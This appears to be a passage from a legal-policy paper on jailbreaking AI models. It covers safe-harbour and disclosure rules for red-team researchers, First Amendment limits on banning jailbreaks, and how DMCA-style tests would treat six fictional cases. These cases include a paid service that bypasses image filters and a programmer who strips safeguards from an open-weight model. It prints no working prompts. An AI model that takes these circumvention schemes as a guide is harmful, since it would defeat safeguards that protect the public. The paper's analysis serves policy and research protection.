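Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. It required researchers to do only what was "minimally required" to prove that the vulnerability existed, and not to reveal it to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. That is reasonable, but a rule like this needs a deadline, or a company could postpone an embarrassing paper indefinitely by never giving notice.

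The models differ most in how they treat publication and in whom they bind.

| Model | Who qualifies | What she must disclose, and to whom | Does it cover publication? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201(g) | Good-faith encryption researchers who tried to get permission; training counts | Notice to the copyright owner counts in her favour | Results, depending on how she releases them; tools only for collaborators and people checking her work | Courts, in cases about access controls |
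| Section 1201(j) | Testers whom the computer's owner or operator has authorised | Sharing with the developer counts in her favour | Not expressly; the factors favour private reporting | Courts, in cases about access controls |
| Copyright Office's security exemption | Good-faith testers of lawfully acquired devices, or testers with permission | No fixed duty | Results, if used primarily for security or safety; not tools | Courts, for the ban on acts only |
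| Justice Department policy (2022) | Anyone who did, and intended, good-faith security research | No fixed duty | No express rule; she must use results primarily for security or safety | Federal prosecutors, but a defendant cannot enforce it |
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Anyone who follows the company's reporting rules | Prompt report to the company | Yes, usually after 90 days, unless it would be illegal | Each company that adopts it |
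| Anthropic's terms, as reported in January 2026 | People testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability | Report to Anthropic | Yes, with timing coordinated with the company | Anthropic |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Good-faith testers of an adopter's AI systems | Report to the adopter under its programme's rules | Supports "responsible disclosure"; details depend on the programme | Each adopter, for systems it owns or controls |

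### Companies choosing their critics

A company that grants permission can refuse researchers who are likely to embarrass it. It can also avoid refusing openly by ignoring an application, or by deciding afterwards that a hostile researcher acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the same proposal, the speaker added that some researchers feared hurting their chances of a job at the companies they tested.

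These accounts come from informal conversations among people who study AI safety, and Longpre and colleagues admitted that their sample was skewed. It left out anyone the risk had deterred from starting. But the incentive is clear without a survey. IBM (2025) uses a definition that requires testers to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM". IBM may mean only damage to its systems, but a critical paper could also harm the company.

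A supporter can reply that someone other than the company can judge the conduct. Section 1201(g) requires only an effort to get permission, and a court decides whether the effort was good enough. Longpre and colleagues proposed that universities or other independent bodies approve researchers, or at least that outsiders review appeals against account closures. A supporter who argues this way answers the objection but also concedes a lot to it, because the argument rules out most of the terms that companies have actually written.

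### Independent researchers

The background factor in section 1201(g) favours people with jobs and degrees. Some commenters to the U.S. Copyright Office wanted to restrict the exception further, to academic, government and commercial researchers. Others pointed out that cryptographers were often self-taught and learned by swapping information online. Much the same is true of the hobbyists who share jailbreaks on forums.

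A new law could leave out the factor about the researcher's background, as the Copyright Office's later definition does. Longpre and colleagues similarly argued that a safe harbour should depend on whether researchers follow the rules, not on who they are. If a fifteen-year-old reports a jailbreak to the developer and waits 90 days, there seems little reason for his age or lack of a degree to matter.

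But some of the disadvantage would remain. Reporting rules involve paperwork, and companies may take a report from Princeton more seriously than one from a teenager with a pseudonym. University approval would make this worse, because each university would be responsible for misuse by the people it approved and so would be wary of strangers. A fixed deadline and a simple public form would help. So would a rule that sending a clear report is enough, even if nobody at the company reads it.

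### Abusers who follow the rules

The objection about disclaimers also applies to judging how research is done and released. A fraudster who can write "for research only" on his website can also write a technical paper, email the developer and wait before publishing. The extortionist who claimed to have collected rewards for reporting flaws to companies he had attacked would already have known how to report them.

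For online services, responsible disclosure is hard for an abuser to imitate because, unlike adding a disclaimer, it requires him to give up what he wants. If he reports a jailbreak and keeps it to himself for 90 days, the developer has had three months to block it, and the abuser's purpose matters much less. If he also sells it during that time, he has broken the rule.

He could still report one jailbreak and sell another. A law can deal with this by judging each release separately, so that past good behaviour doesn't excuse a later sale. Detecting a private sale is harder, since it may leave no public trace, but every rule discussed so far has that problem.

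The answer is much weaker for open-weight models, because a 90-day wait doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. An abuser could follow every step and then publish a tool that works as well as it did on the first day. For these models, a conduct rule would have to restrict who gets the tool rather than when they get it. The tool-sharing provision in section 1201(g) is a reasonable starting point, because it lets collaborators and people checking the results have the tool without letting the author post it publicly. This would hinder science, since a stranger who doubts the result would have to ask the author for the tool to test it.

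### Promises that bind only one company

Many AI products involve several companies, as when a shop offers its customers a chatbot that runs on another company's model. The shop can adopt HackerOne's safe harbour and promise not to sue a researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot, but the safe harbour covers only systems that the shop owns or controls. The company that made the model has made no such promise, so it could still close the researcher's account or sue her.

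Companies can reduce this risk but not remove it. A company that adopts HackerOne's terms agrees to support a researcher if someone else sues her, which might help her show that she had permission. GitHub goes further in its own programme. Before it shares even the anonymous content of a report with an affected third party, it asks that party to commit to not taking legal action against the researcher.

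No company can promise researchers that they won't be prosecuted. Longpre and colleagues accepted that their legal safe harbour covered only civil claims. They thought protection against prosecution might need a statute, though a policy like the Justice Department's could help in the meantime.

Even prosecutors who follow the 2022 policy have other laws available. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes a planned study of online age checks. The researchers had designed it to avoid unauthorised access to any system, but then realised that showing false information to the age checkers might raise problems under fraud and identity laws. Their list of potentially deceptive methods includes false names, false email addresses, and misleading prompts sent to a language model. A researcher who opens an account under an invented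 name to test a jailbreak could face the same problem, even if she has reported everything she found and the hacking policy protects her. It is unclear whether a court would call that fraud, and a statutory safe harbour that mentioned only hacking and copyright would not settle the question.

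## How far free speech law limits a ban on jailbreaks

Any US law against publishing jailbreaks would have to survive the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Much of what it would cover is writing, such as a research paper or a few paragraphs of English on a forum. Eric Corley made a free speech argument for DeCSS and lost, but the judges relied on facts about software that are only partly true of jailbreaks. Where those facts don't hold, the distributor's purpose matters much more.

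### Why Corley's free speech argument failed

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with Corley that computer code is speech. It reasoned that instructions count as speech if they convey information to a human reader, even if a computer can also carry them out. Programmers, for example, learn from reading each other's programs. The judges wrote that a recipe is still speech even though the cook needs an oven, and that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English.

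The next step was to decide how strongly the First Amendment protects code. A law that restricts speech because of its content must serve a compelling government interest by the least restrictive means available. Few laws survive this test, called strict scrutiny. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on the volume of concerts, faces only intermediate scrutiny. It must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

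Corley argued that a program is like a blueprint or a recipe. The judges disagreed because a recipe "cannot yield any functional result without human comprehension of its content", and someone must also decide to follow it and do the cooking. A person with DeCSS can decrypt a film with a click, without understanding the code. The court therefore treated code as having two components, one that informs people and one that makes a machine act.

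The judges held that the DMCA restricted DeCSS only because of what the program made a computer do. They compared this to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them. So intermediate scrutiny applied, and the injunction passed. Preventing unauthorised access to films was a substantial interest, and Corley had not suggested any way to share the ideas in the code without making the program available worldwide.

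This reasoning has a gap, because a program does nothing until somebody runs it. Kaplan had tried to fill the gap at trial, and the appeal judges quoted him at length. He wrote that "the only rational assumption" was that people would use a program like DeCSS once it was out. He compared a pirate's printing press to a poisoned well, because closing the well stops the illness. He compared DeCSS to a contagious disease, because everyone who receives the program can pass it on. He was predicting how people would behave, since the studios had no direct evidence of piracy with DeCSS.

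### Green v. Department of Justice

A second appeals court, in Washington, D.C., has since reached much the same conclusion. Matthew Green and Andrew Huang sued the government in 2016, arguing that section 1201 violated the First Amendment. Green is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who looks for security flaws, and Huang is an engineer who wanted to sell a device for getting past the copy protection on video streams.

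In 2022 the court refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Computer Code Can Be Regulated Because of What It Does* reproduces much of Judge Tatel's opinion. The government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, but Tatel still found the law content-neutral. He relied on a recent Supreme Court decision about a city that banned signs advertising things sold elsewhere. Officials had to read a sign to apply the rule, but only to learn whether the product was sold nearby. Similarly, a judge applying the DMCA has to read a program, but only to learn what it does.

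Green and Huang then dropped the claims about their own projects and argued that the law was too broad to enforce against anyone. Pillard (2024) rejected this argument in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, writing that Section 1201 regulates conduct, and that much of that conduct, such as repairing a smart alarm clock, has nothing to do with expression. She left open whether the section might be unconstitutional when applied to a particular speaker.

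The dispute over Green's planned book is more useful to researchers. He wanted to teach security research with instructions "in both English and in software code" for getting past protections. The courts concluded that the tool ban probably would not cover the book. The trial judge reasoned that it would be designed, used and marketed for education. Their conclusion helps authors, but it rests on the statute, and no court held that the Constitution protects such a book. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Judge Illston's ruling against 321 Studios, since a working program printed in a textbook is arguably a part of the book designed for circumvention.

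### A jailbreak in ordinary English

Suppose a researcher publishes a paper that includes a working jailbreak written in two paragraphs of plain English. It looks like a recipe, but anyone who pastes it into a chatbot gets a result within seconds.

The argument for treating a jailbreak prompt as a tool is that the Second Circuit distinguished code from recipes by how much a human has to do, not by the language they are written in. A person can paste in the prompt without understanding why it works, and can send it to thousands of others just as easily. The judges noted in a footnote that rudimentary programs could already turn English descriptions into code, and predicted that "instructions to other humans will increasingly be executable by computers as well".

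The same footnote also supports the other side. The judges mentioned these programs as a further reason to protect code, not as a reason to regulate English. They wrote that prose instructions for writing a program "are clearly protected", whatever might be said about the program itself. If a prompt loses its protection because a machine can follow it, a cake recipe would lose its protection once a robot could follow it, and the government could regulate more and more ordinary writing as chatbots improve.

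A court could consider a jailbreak's function separately from its message. A defender of the researcher might object that the two are inseparable, because a jailbreak in English works only because of what its words say, whereas a skeleton key engraved with a slogan would still open a cell if the slogan were filed off. This objection is less persuasive than it sounds, because DeCSS could not have worked without its ideas either, and the court still treated its function separately. Tatel's reasoning also allows a judge to read a text to find out what it does.

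The defender has a better argument about what happens after someone runs the program or prompt. DeCSS produced an unprotected film, which was exactly what the DMCA was meant to prevent. A jailbreak often produces more writing, such as a scam email or instructions for a weapon, and nobody is defrauded or injured until a person reads it and decides to use it. In these cases, the harm still depends on the human understanding and action that the judges found missing from DeCSS.

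This argument does not cover every output. If a jailbreak gets an image generator to produce a sexual picture of a real person without their consent, the picture is already an injury. If it gets a model with control of a computer to break into someone's network, the harm happens without a reader acting on the output. A program that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model is ordinary software, so the judges' description of code applies directly to it.

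So a jailbreak prompt is probably both speech and a tool, as DeCSS was. But the case for regulating it as a tool is strong when the machine directly causes harm and much weaker when it only produces text. The Corley and Green cases both concerned conventional software, so neither settles how a court would treat English prompts.

### Whether a ban based on harmful outputs can be neutral

Calling the prompt a tool would not be enough for a ban to survive a free speech challenge. The government would still have to justify the ban without reference to the content of speech, and the Second Circuit, quoting the Supreme Court, treated the government's purpose as "the controlling consideration". The government could argue that its purpose is to protect safeguards, just as the DMCA protects encryption.

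But an AI safeguard blocks or allows answers based on their content, whereas DVD encryption scrambled every film in the same way, whether it was a cartoon or a political documentary. The legislature would have little reason to protect the safeguard if it had no objection to any of the blocked answers.

Kaplan anticipated a problem of this kind. He called his decision "a very narrow holding" and limited it to restrictions that meet three conditions:

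- The program circumvents access controls on copyrighted works in digital form.
- There is no other practical way to prevent people from using the program to infringe copyright.
- The government wants to stop the program from performing its function, not to suppress a message.

In a footnote to this passage, he imagined a program that taught students either evolution or creationism. It would be functional too, but he thought a ban on it might rest on the message it delivered to the student, and so "quite clearly be content based". A law that banned jailbreaks because they make chatbots say forbidden things would be very similar. It is hard to see any difference if the forbidden things included insults to politicians or sexual fiction about adults.

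The government's best reply is that it is worried about crimes, not ideas. Kaplan relied on a Supreme Court decision that let a city keep adult cinemas away from homes and schools because the city was concerned about their effects on the neighbourhood, not the films. This argument would work fairly well for a jailbreak that makes a model attack a network, but less well for instructions, because their danger comes from the reader learning what they say.

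*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which Pillard cites on when strict scrutiny applies, supports the same conclusion. Some Americans wanted to teach government-listed terrorist organisations how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court held that the ban on helping such groups regulated these people's speech by its content, because whether they broke the law depended on what they taught. It still upheld the ban, so a content-based law can be constitutional. But the Court had findings from Congress about how any support helped terrorists, and it stressed that the ban did not cover people who spoke independently of the groups. Most researchers who publish a jailbreak also speak independently.

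Kaplan's second condition is also a problem for the government, because a company can often block a published jailbreak on its online service. Under intermediate scrutiny, this would not necessarily defeat the law. The Second Circuit upheld the injunction even though it accepted that the government could instead punish people who gained unauthorised access to films. Under strict scrutiny, an alternative that worked as well and restricted less speech would defeat the law. The government would have a stronger case against jailbreaks for open-weight models, because the company cannot block them in this way.

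Kaplan added that he would have ruled the same way even if the DMCA were content-based, because he thought the trial had shown an imminent danger that far outweighed the need to circulate DeCSS. A government that made this argument for a jailbreak ban would need its own evidence of such a danger. The study of cybercrime forums by Hughes and colleagues would not help, because it found criminals complaining that jailbreaks soon stopped working. A ban on publishing any jailbreak, for any purpose, therefore looks vulnerable. It might survive if a court accepted that it was content-neutral, but probably not otherwise.

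### Instructions for committing crimes

The government has another argument that does not require a court to treat English text as a functional tool. Courts have often allowed the government to punish people who tell others how to commit crimes, and the speaker's state of mind matters a great deal in these cases.

The usual starting point is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). The Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had said at a rally that there might have to be "some revengeance taken" if the government continued to suppress white people. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

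A research paper would almost never meet the *Brandenburg* test, and most sales of jailbreaks would not meet it either. Someone who sells a jailbreak to a fraudster is not urging him to commit fraud, and the fraud may be weeks away. If *Brandenburg* applied to everything that helps a criminal, a harmful-purpose test would be nearly useless.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Luttig (1997) held that the First Amendment did not bar a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry murdered a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father had hired him in order to inherit a $2 million settlement. Perry had closely followed the manual, *Hit Man*, down to the model of rifle and the homemade silencer. The victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting the murders.

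Luttig, writing for a federal appeals court, read *Brandenburg* as protecting people who argue that breaking the law is justified, but not people who teach methods of murder to those who want to commit it. He relied partly on earlier criminal cases, including one about a man who sold mail-order instructions for making illegal drugs and another about a computer program for recording and analysing illegal bets. The court in the betting case had found the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity" to keep free speech protection. A jailbreak is more like the betting program than like a murder manual, because the program did part of the criminals' work.

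Paladin had made Luttig's decision easier by conceding that it intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire. It apparently made the concession so that the court could rule on the First Amendment alone. Paladin later argued that it had "intended" this only in the sense that it knew some readers would be criminals, but Luttig would not let it rewrite the concession. He added that even without the concession, a jury could infer a purpose of helping murderers, because the book called itself "an instruction book on murder" and encouraged readers to kill.

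The difference between those two senses of "intended" matters greatly to researchers. Luttig held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher whose specific purpose is to assist a crime. But he thought it might sometimes prevent liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that somebody could misuse the information. He did not have to decide this, because Paladin's concession would have met the stricter standard. When television networks and newspapers warned that the ruling would endanger them, he answered that there would "almost never" be evidence that an ordinary publisher wanted to help criminals.

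The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, according to a note by the European Audiovisual Observatory, so the decision stood. But it binds federal courts in only a few states, and the case involved an unusually bad book and an unusually damaging concession.

### Teaching people to make bombs

Congress wrote a similar requirement into a federal crime in 1999. Section 842(p) of title 18 makes it a crime to teach people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about how to do it, with a certain intent or knowledge. The person must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or give it to someone *knowing that this recipient* intends to use it for one.

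The second situation requires knowing that a particular person has bad intentions. A chemist who publishes a textbook can be sure that some reader does, but that isn't enough, because she doesn't know which one. She would be liable if a man told her he was planning to bomb a courthouse and she then sent him the relevant chapter, even if she hoped he would fail.

Luttig quoted the Justice Department's 1997 advice to Congress that the government could punish the publication of dangerous instructions if the publisher wanted to facilitate crime. He also cited a 1972 decision that upheld an older law against teaching people to make explosives. The court in that case had read the law as requiring "intent or knowledge" that the information would be used in a civil disorder. So laws of this kind have decent support, as long as they require more than an awareness that somebody might misuse the information.

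As written, section 842(p) would not cover most jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on many subjects is not obviously information about explosives, even if someone uses it to ask about them. A legislature would have to write a new offence to cover jailbreaks.

### What a research paper would risk

Each of these rules would treat a paper that prints a working jailbreak differently.

| Rule | State of mind required | Likely result for the paper's author |
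|---|---|---|
| *Brandenburg* | Aims to bring about an imminent crime, which is also likely | Not liable |
| *Rice* | A specific purpose of assisting crime is enough; knowledge of possible misuse may not be | Not liable without evidence that she wanted crimes |
| Section 842(p), if extended to jailbreaks | Intends use in a violent crime, or knows that a particular recipient plans one | Not liable for publishing; possibly liable for sending it to someone who has told her his plans |
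| A ban like the one in *Corley* | Knowingly makes the tool available | Liable, unless an exception covers her |

A purpose element would therefore help a jailbreak law considerably, provided the purpose it requires is a harmful one. The harmful-purpose test resembles the standards in *Rice* and the first half of section 842(p), and it has a reasonable chance of surviving however a court classifies the prompt. If the prompt is a tool, the test makes the government prove more than the Constitution requires, since the Second Circuit rejected Corley's argument that the government had to prove an intent to cause harm. If the prompt is speech, the purpose of assisting a crime takes it outside the First Amendment's protection.

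The purpose in Kaplan's linking test would not do this, because a researcher who prints a jailbreak means to spread it. A purpose of obtaining whatever outputs an AI company forbids would not do it either. Some of these outputs, such as racist jokes, are generally legal in the United States, and helping people do something legal is not aiding a crime. The list of serious crimes in the harmful-purpose test therefore matters to whether the test is constitutional, as well as whether it is fair.

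Rules about how researchers release their work raise a different difficulty, because they could amount to licensing speech. Green and Huang argued that the Librarian of Congress acts as a censor by deciding who may circumvent access controls. Pillard rejected this because breaking a digital lock, like trespassing, is not something people normally do in order to speak. She contrasted it with a city's rule that newspapers needed the mayor's permission to put racks on the pavement, which the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to challenge as a licensing scheme for speech. A law that made researchers get an official's approval before publishing a jailbreak would be much closer to the rule on newspaper racks. A fixed 90-day wait would be easier to defend, because officials could not use it to single out papers they disliked.

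The government could avoid some of this by making the wait a condition of an exception to an already valid ban. A researcher who ignored the condition would then lose only the exception. But Pillard left room for future challenges to exemptions that favour some viewpoints over others, so an exception open only to researchers who praised the companies would probably fail.

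## The tests applied to six jailbreak cases

A law can satisfy the First Amendment and still punish the wrong people. This section applies the DMCA's tests and the proposed alternatives to the same six jailbreak cases to show whom each would punish.

Section 1201 probably does not cover AI safeguards. For this comparison, suppose that Congress has passed a law protecting them as the DMCA protects encryption, so that getting past a safeguard without the developer's permission counts as circumvention. Suppose also that everyone knows about the law, so nobody can use the defence that worked for ElcomSoft.

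### The six cases

1. Two university researchers write code that generates jailbreaks for several chatbots. They tell the developers, wait 90 days, and publish a paper with the dangerous outputs blacked out. They also post the code so that anyone can repeat the experiment.
2. A hobbyist runs a free web page of prompts that get past the safeguards of popular chatbots. He copied most of them from forums. Every week he tests them and deletes the ones that have stopped working, but he never contacts the developers.
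3. A security firm sells companies a program that tries thousands of jailbreaks on a chatbot and reports which ones worked.
4. A group steals other people's accounts with an AI company and uses them to run a paid service. Its customers receive sexual images of real people, which the company's filters would normally block.
5. A journalist reports that a chatbot will explain how to commit a serious crime. She asks the company for comment a week before publication, and her story links to the page where a stranger posted the working jailbreak.
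6. A programmer downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards, and uploads the result for anyone to use. Her description says only that the model no longer refuses requests.

All six are fictional, though the paid service closely follows what Microsoft alleged about Storm-2139.

### The results

The design prong depends on whether somebody made the tool primarily for circumvention, and the marketing prong on whether the distributor marketed it for that use. The linking test concerns web links, but its requirements of knowledge and a purpose of spreading the tool can apply to any distributor. The harmful-purpose test depends on whether the distributor wanted people to use the tool for a listed serious crime. The good-faith test adapts the three encryption research factors (release, background and notice) to AI safeguards.

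In every column of the table but the last, "caught" means that the distributor would be liable. In the last column, it means that he would not qualify for the researchers' exception.

| Case | Design prong | Marketing prong | Linking test | Harmful-purpose test | Good-faith factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | Caught, for the code | Uncertain | Caught, for the code | Cleared | Paper cleared; code uncertain |
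| Hobbyist's collection | Caught | Probably caught | Caught | Cleared | Caught |
| Testing tool | Depends on permission | Depends on permission | Depends on permission | Cleared | Cleared, if the testing has permission |
| Paid service | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Journalist's link | Caught | Probably cleared | Uncertain | Cleared | Uncertain |
| Open-weight model | Probably caught | Probably caught | Probably caught | Cleared | Probably caught |

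The design prong covers five of the six cases and could also cover the sixth, the testing tool. On these facts, the harmful-purpose test covers only the paid service. The harmful-purpose test and the good-faith factors are the two serious candidates for separating researchers from abusers, but they give opposite results for the hobbyist and the open-weight model.

### The researchers' code

Blacking out the dangerous outputs doesn't help the researchers under the design prong, because the code that produces the jailbreaks is still public. They wrote the code to get past safeguards, and their scientific reasons matter no more than Johansen's wish for a Linux player did to the New York court. They would probably have been safe if they had published the paper without the code or any working jailbreak.

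The marketing prong is harder to apply because the researchers tell readers that the code defeats safeguards, but present it as a way to measure how often safeguards fail. In Corley's case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit discussed a loosely similar problem from its earlier decision about Recurrence, a program that signalled when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing", so the court judged the program as they marketed it and held that the government could make them register as trading advisers. It accepted that the same signals might be protected speech for a customer who treated them as advice.

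That decision was about free speech, so it is only an analogy, but it shows that a court can treat identical software differently depending on how the distributor presents it. The researchers would have a fair argument if they gave instructions for repeating the experiment, and a much weaker one if they promised that the code "works on every major chatbot".

The paper does well under the good-faith factors because the researchers work in the field, gave the developers notice, and published in a way that advances knowledge. The public code is harder to defend, because the encryption exception lets a researcher share a tool only with collaborators and people checking the results. The outcome would depend on whether strangers can download the code freely or have to ask for it.

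### The testing tool

The security firm's position depends on who has given permission. The Second Circuit explained in a footnote that the DMCA allows people to traffic in technology for getting past a protection if the owner of the protected material authorises the circumvention. A bank that built its own chatbot can therefore authorise the firm's tests, and a program made for such customers is like a lock pick made for locksmiths.

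But a shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model can authorise tests only of the filters the shop added. If the other company forbids jailbreaking, the firm has sold the shop a tool for circumventing that company's safeguards.

It would help most to know whether the program runs only on systems that the customer has shown it is entitled to test. Such a restriction would be good evidence of what the firm designed the program for. Without it, a customer could easily use the program on a competitor's chatbot. The firm would still pass the harmful-purpose test, unless it wanted customers to do this to commit a listed crime.

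The case would be simpler if the customer were a government agency. Section 1201(e), as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, exempts lawfully authorised work on the security of government computers, including work by contractors. The exemption applies to the whole section, including its bans on tools. If Congress copied it into the new law, a firm hired to test a federal agency's chatbot would not need to satisfy any good-faith factors.

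### The paid service

The group running the paid service fails every test. It built its software to get past the filters, advertises it for that purpose, and knows that this is illegal. It wants customers to obtain sexual images of people who have not consented, because it sells those images. It has told the AI company nothing, and it could not qualify for an exception that requires researchers to obey the hacking laws.

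The complaint against Storm-2139 suggests how a plaintiff might prove a harmful purpose. Besides the instructions for making harmful images, Microsoft alleged that the defendants' system could remove the data identifying an image as made with Microsoft's service. An honest tester would have little use for that feature, though the feature alone would not prove much.

The case does reveal a gap in the harmful-purpose test, which covers people who make a jailbreak available to others. The group could argue that it never gave anyone a jailbreak. It ran the jailbreak on its own computers and sent customers only the images. The DMCA avoids this problem because its ban on tools covers a "service" as well as a product. A jailbreak law should also cover people who run a jailbreak for others.

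Many countries could prosecute the group without a jailbreak law, because it sells access through stolen accounts. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), covers passwords and access codes as well as hacking tools. It covers a hacking tool only if the tool was designed or adapted primarily for a computer crime, but it covers any password that the distributor intends somebody to use for one. Countries may opt out of much of Article 6, but not the part about selling and distributing passwords.

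This is a closer precedent for the harmful-purpose test than the treaty's rule on tools is, because a stolen password, like a jailbreak, is the same no matter who distributes it.

However, Article 6 applies only to crimes against computers and data, not to fraud or abuse images, which the treaty covers in other articles. If the group opened and paid for its own accounts, the law on stolen passwords would no longer apply, but the harmful-purpose test would still cover the group's conduct.

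### The journalist's link

The design prong concerns the tool, so it doesn't help the journalist that she designed nothing. The page she links to contains a working jailbreak. Her best protection is the linking test, which the trial judge in Corley's case added because he worried about people in her position.

It is unclear whether the test would work for the journalist. She wants readers to believe her story and may think they need to see the jailbreak for themselves. Corley said much the same, though his promise of free films strengthened the case against him. Readers can't check the jailbreak without getting it, so even an honest journalist may intend to spread it to prove her point.

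The outcome would probably depend on the wording around the link. "Try it yourself" suggests she wants readers to have the jailbreak, while a plain reference to the post where she found it suggests she is citing a source. Since the linking test requires clear and convincing evidence, she should win if her purpose is in real doubt.

The good-faith factors fit her case poorly because she isn't doing research and has no training in the field. Her request for comment did give the company notice, and the outcome would depend on whether the company had blocked the jailbreak before she published. If it had, her link is probably harmless, but if not, she could have made her point with a screenshot of the answer instead of the link.

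### The hobbyist's collection

The hobbyist passes the harmful-purpose test because he doesn't want anyone to commit a crime. He enjoys outwitting chatbots and likes having the best list on the internet. The Second Circuit described the hackers for whom Corley wrote as a mixture of serious scholars, enthusiasts, people who might hope to promote security, mischief-makers and thieves. The hobbyist's visitors are presumably just as mixed. He knows that some of them are thieves, but he still passes because knowing this is different from wanting to help them.

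He fails almost all of the good-faith factors. He gives the developers no notice, and he publishes complete working prompts without any analysis a reader could learn from. His lack of formal training also counts against him.

The good-faith factors arguably give the better answer here. Users of cybercrime forums complain that the jailbreaks they find soon stop working, and the hobbyist solves this problem for them by testing his list every week. He may therefore be more useful to an unskilled fraudster than the researchers are, even though he intends no more harm than they do.

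But the developers can read his page too, and a company that checks it daily gets a free, current list of its failures. Nobody has measured whether the companies or the fraudsters act on it faster.

The hobbyist's reply to a single email could decide the case under the harmful-purpose test. Suppose a visitor writes that he was using one of the prompts to produce fake invoices and that it has stopped working. If the hobbyist sends a replacement, he will probably fail the test. If he refuses and blocks the visitor, that is good evidence in his favour.

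Under the good-faith factors, the deciding fact would be whether he reported each prompt and gave the developer time to block it before posting it. If he did, most of the prompts would no longer work by the time he posted them, so his page would be of little use to fraudsters, though it might still interest researchers.

### The open-weight model

It is debatable whether a model without safeguards is a circumvention tool. DeCSS, which decrypted films, was a circumvention tool, but the decrypted films were not. The programmer's model looks more like a decrypted film, because the people who download it have no safeguards left to get past. On this view, the design prong would cover the software she used to remove the safeguards but not the model she uploaded.

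The opposing argument is that a decrypted film only plays, whereas her model keeps producing new outputs that the safeguards were meant to prevent. The DMCA's definition of circumvention includes removing or deactivating a protection, and its tool ban extends to any "part" of a product. She altered part of the model solely to stop it from refusing requests. This argument seems slightly stronger, but a new law should state whether it covers modified models.

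If the developer's licence lets anyone modify the model for any purpose, the programmer can say that she removed the safeguards with the developer's permission. Two people could then upload equally dangerous models, and only the one with the stricter licence might fail the DMCA's tests.

Under the harmful-purpose test, her brief description is not enough to make her liable. People have many reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse requests, including writing violent fiction and studying how safeguards work. Training the model further on successful scam messages, or announcing it on a forum for trading stolen card numbers, would have been strong evidence that she wanted people to use it for fraud.

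She probably fails the good-faith factors because she gave the model to everyone and didn't tell the developer. Her choice of recipients would be decisive, because telling the developer achieves little once people have copies. If she had shared the model only with researchers who explained what they wanted to test, she would have a much better claim to good faith.

This disagreement matters more than the one about the hobbyist, because a court that wrongly lets her release go ahead can't correct the mistake later.

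### Counting the mistakes

Any of these tests will sometimes catch a genuine researcher or miss someone jailbreaking for misuse. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the following ones are invented to show how the two kinds of error trade off.

Suppose people release 1,000 jailbreaks in a year, 50 of them for misuse. A broad test correctly flags 90 per cent of those 50 but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. A strict test correctly flags only 60 per cent of the 50 but wrongly flags just 1 per cent of the others.

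| | Broad test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Abusers missed | 5 | 20 |
| Others wrongly flagged, out of 950 | 95 | About 10 |
| Abusers as a share of everyone flagged | 32% | About 75% |

About two thirds of the people the broad test flags are not abusers, even though it is right about 90 per cent of each group. There are 19 times as many other people as abusers, so the 10 per cent of them it wrongly flags outnumber the abusers it correctly flags.

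The broad test catches 15 more abusers than the strict test but wrongly flags about 85 more people, or between five and six for each extra abuser caught. So the broad test is better only if missing an abuser does more than five or six times as much damage as wrongly flagging someone.

This ratio depends on how common abuse is. If people had built 200 of the 1,000 releases for misuse, the broad test would catch 60 more abusers than the strict one and wrongly flag 72 more people, or 1.2 for each extra abuser caught. A broad test might therefore suit a criminal forum better than a research conference, even if it were equally accurate in both places.

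If a test misses an abuser, his customers can keep using the jailbreak. The harm may be small if they could easily get another jailbreak, or if the police can charge them with fraud anyway. It may be very large if the jailbreak helps with a weapon or if nobody can undo the release. The abusers a strict test misses are probably the careful ones who avoid advertising, and they may have fewer customers. If so, a test that catches 60 per cent of abusers could prevent more than 60 per cent of the harm.

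A person whom the test wrongly flags may lose her savings as well as her research. Microsoft counted at least 2,500 instances of trafficking in its complaint, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million at the DMCA's rates. A court that counted downloads in the same way could bankrupt the hobbyist. Researchers who hear about the case may also stop publishing, and developers would then learn about fewer flaws. The table leaves these researchers out because they never release anything for a court to judge.

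### Who has to prove what

The broad and strict tests could be the same test with a different burden of proof. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evidence clearly points to a harmful purpose for 40 of the 1,000 distributors, 30 of whom are abusers. For another 100, including 15 abusers, the evidence is ambiguous. If the prosecutor has to prove a harmful purpose, those 100 go free and only the 40 are caught, which is the strict test's result of 30 abusers and 10 others. If distributors have to prove good faith, the 100 are caught too, which gives the broad test's result of 45 abusers and 95 others.

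The hobbyist and the programmer would be among the 100. Neither has left evidence of a criminal aim, and neither can show the careful conduct of a good researcher, so their cases could depend more on who bears the burden of proof than on whether the law examines purpose or conduct.

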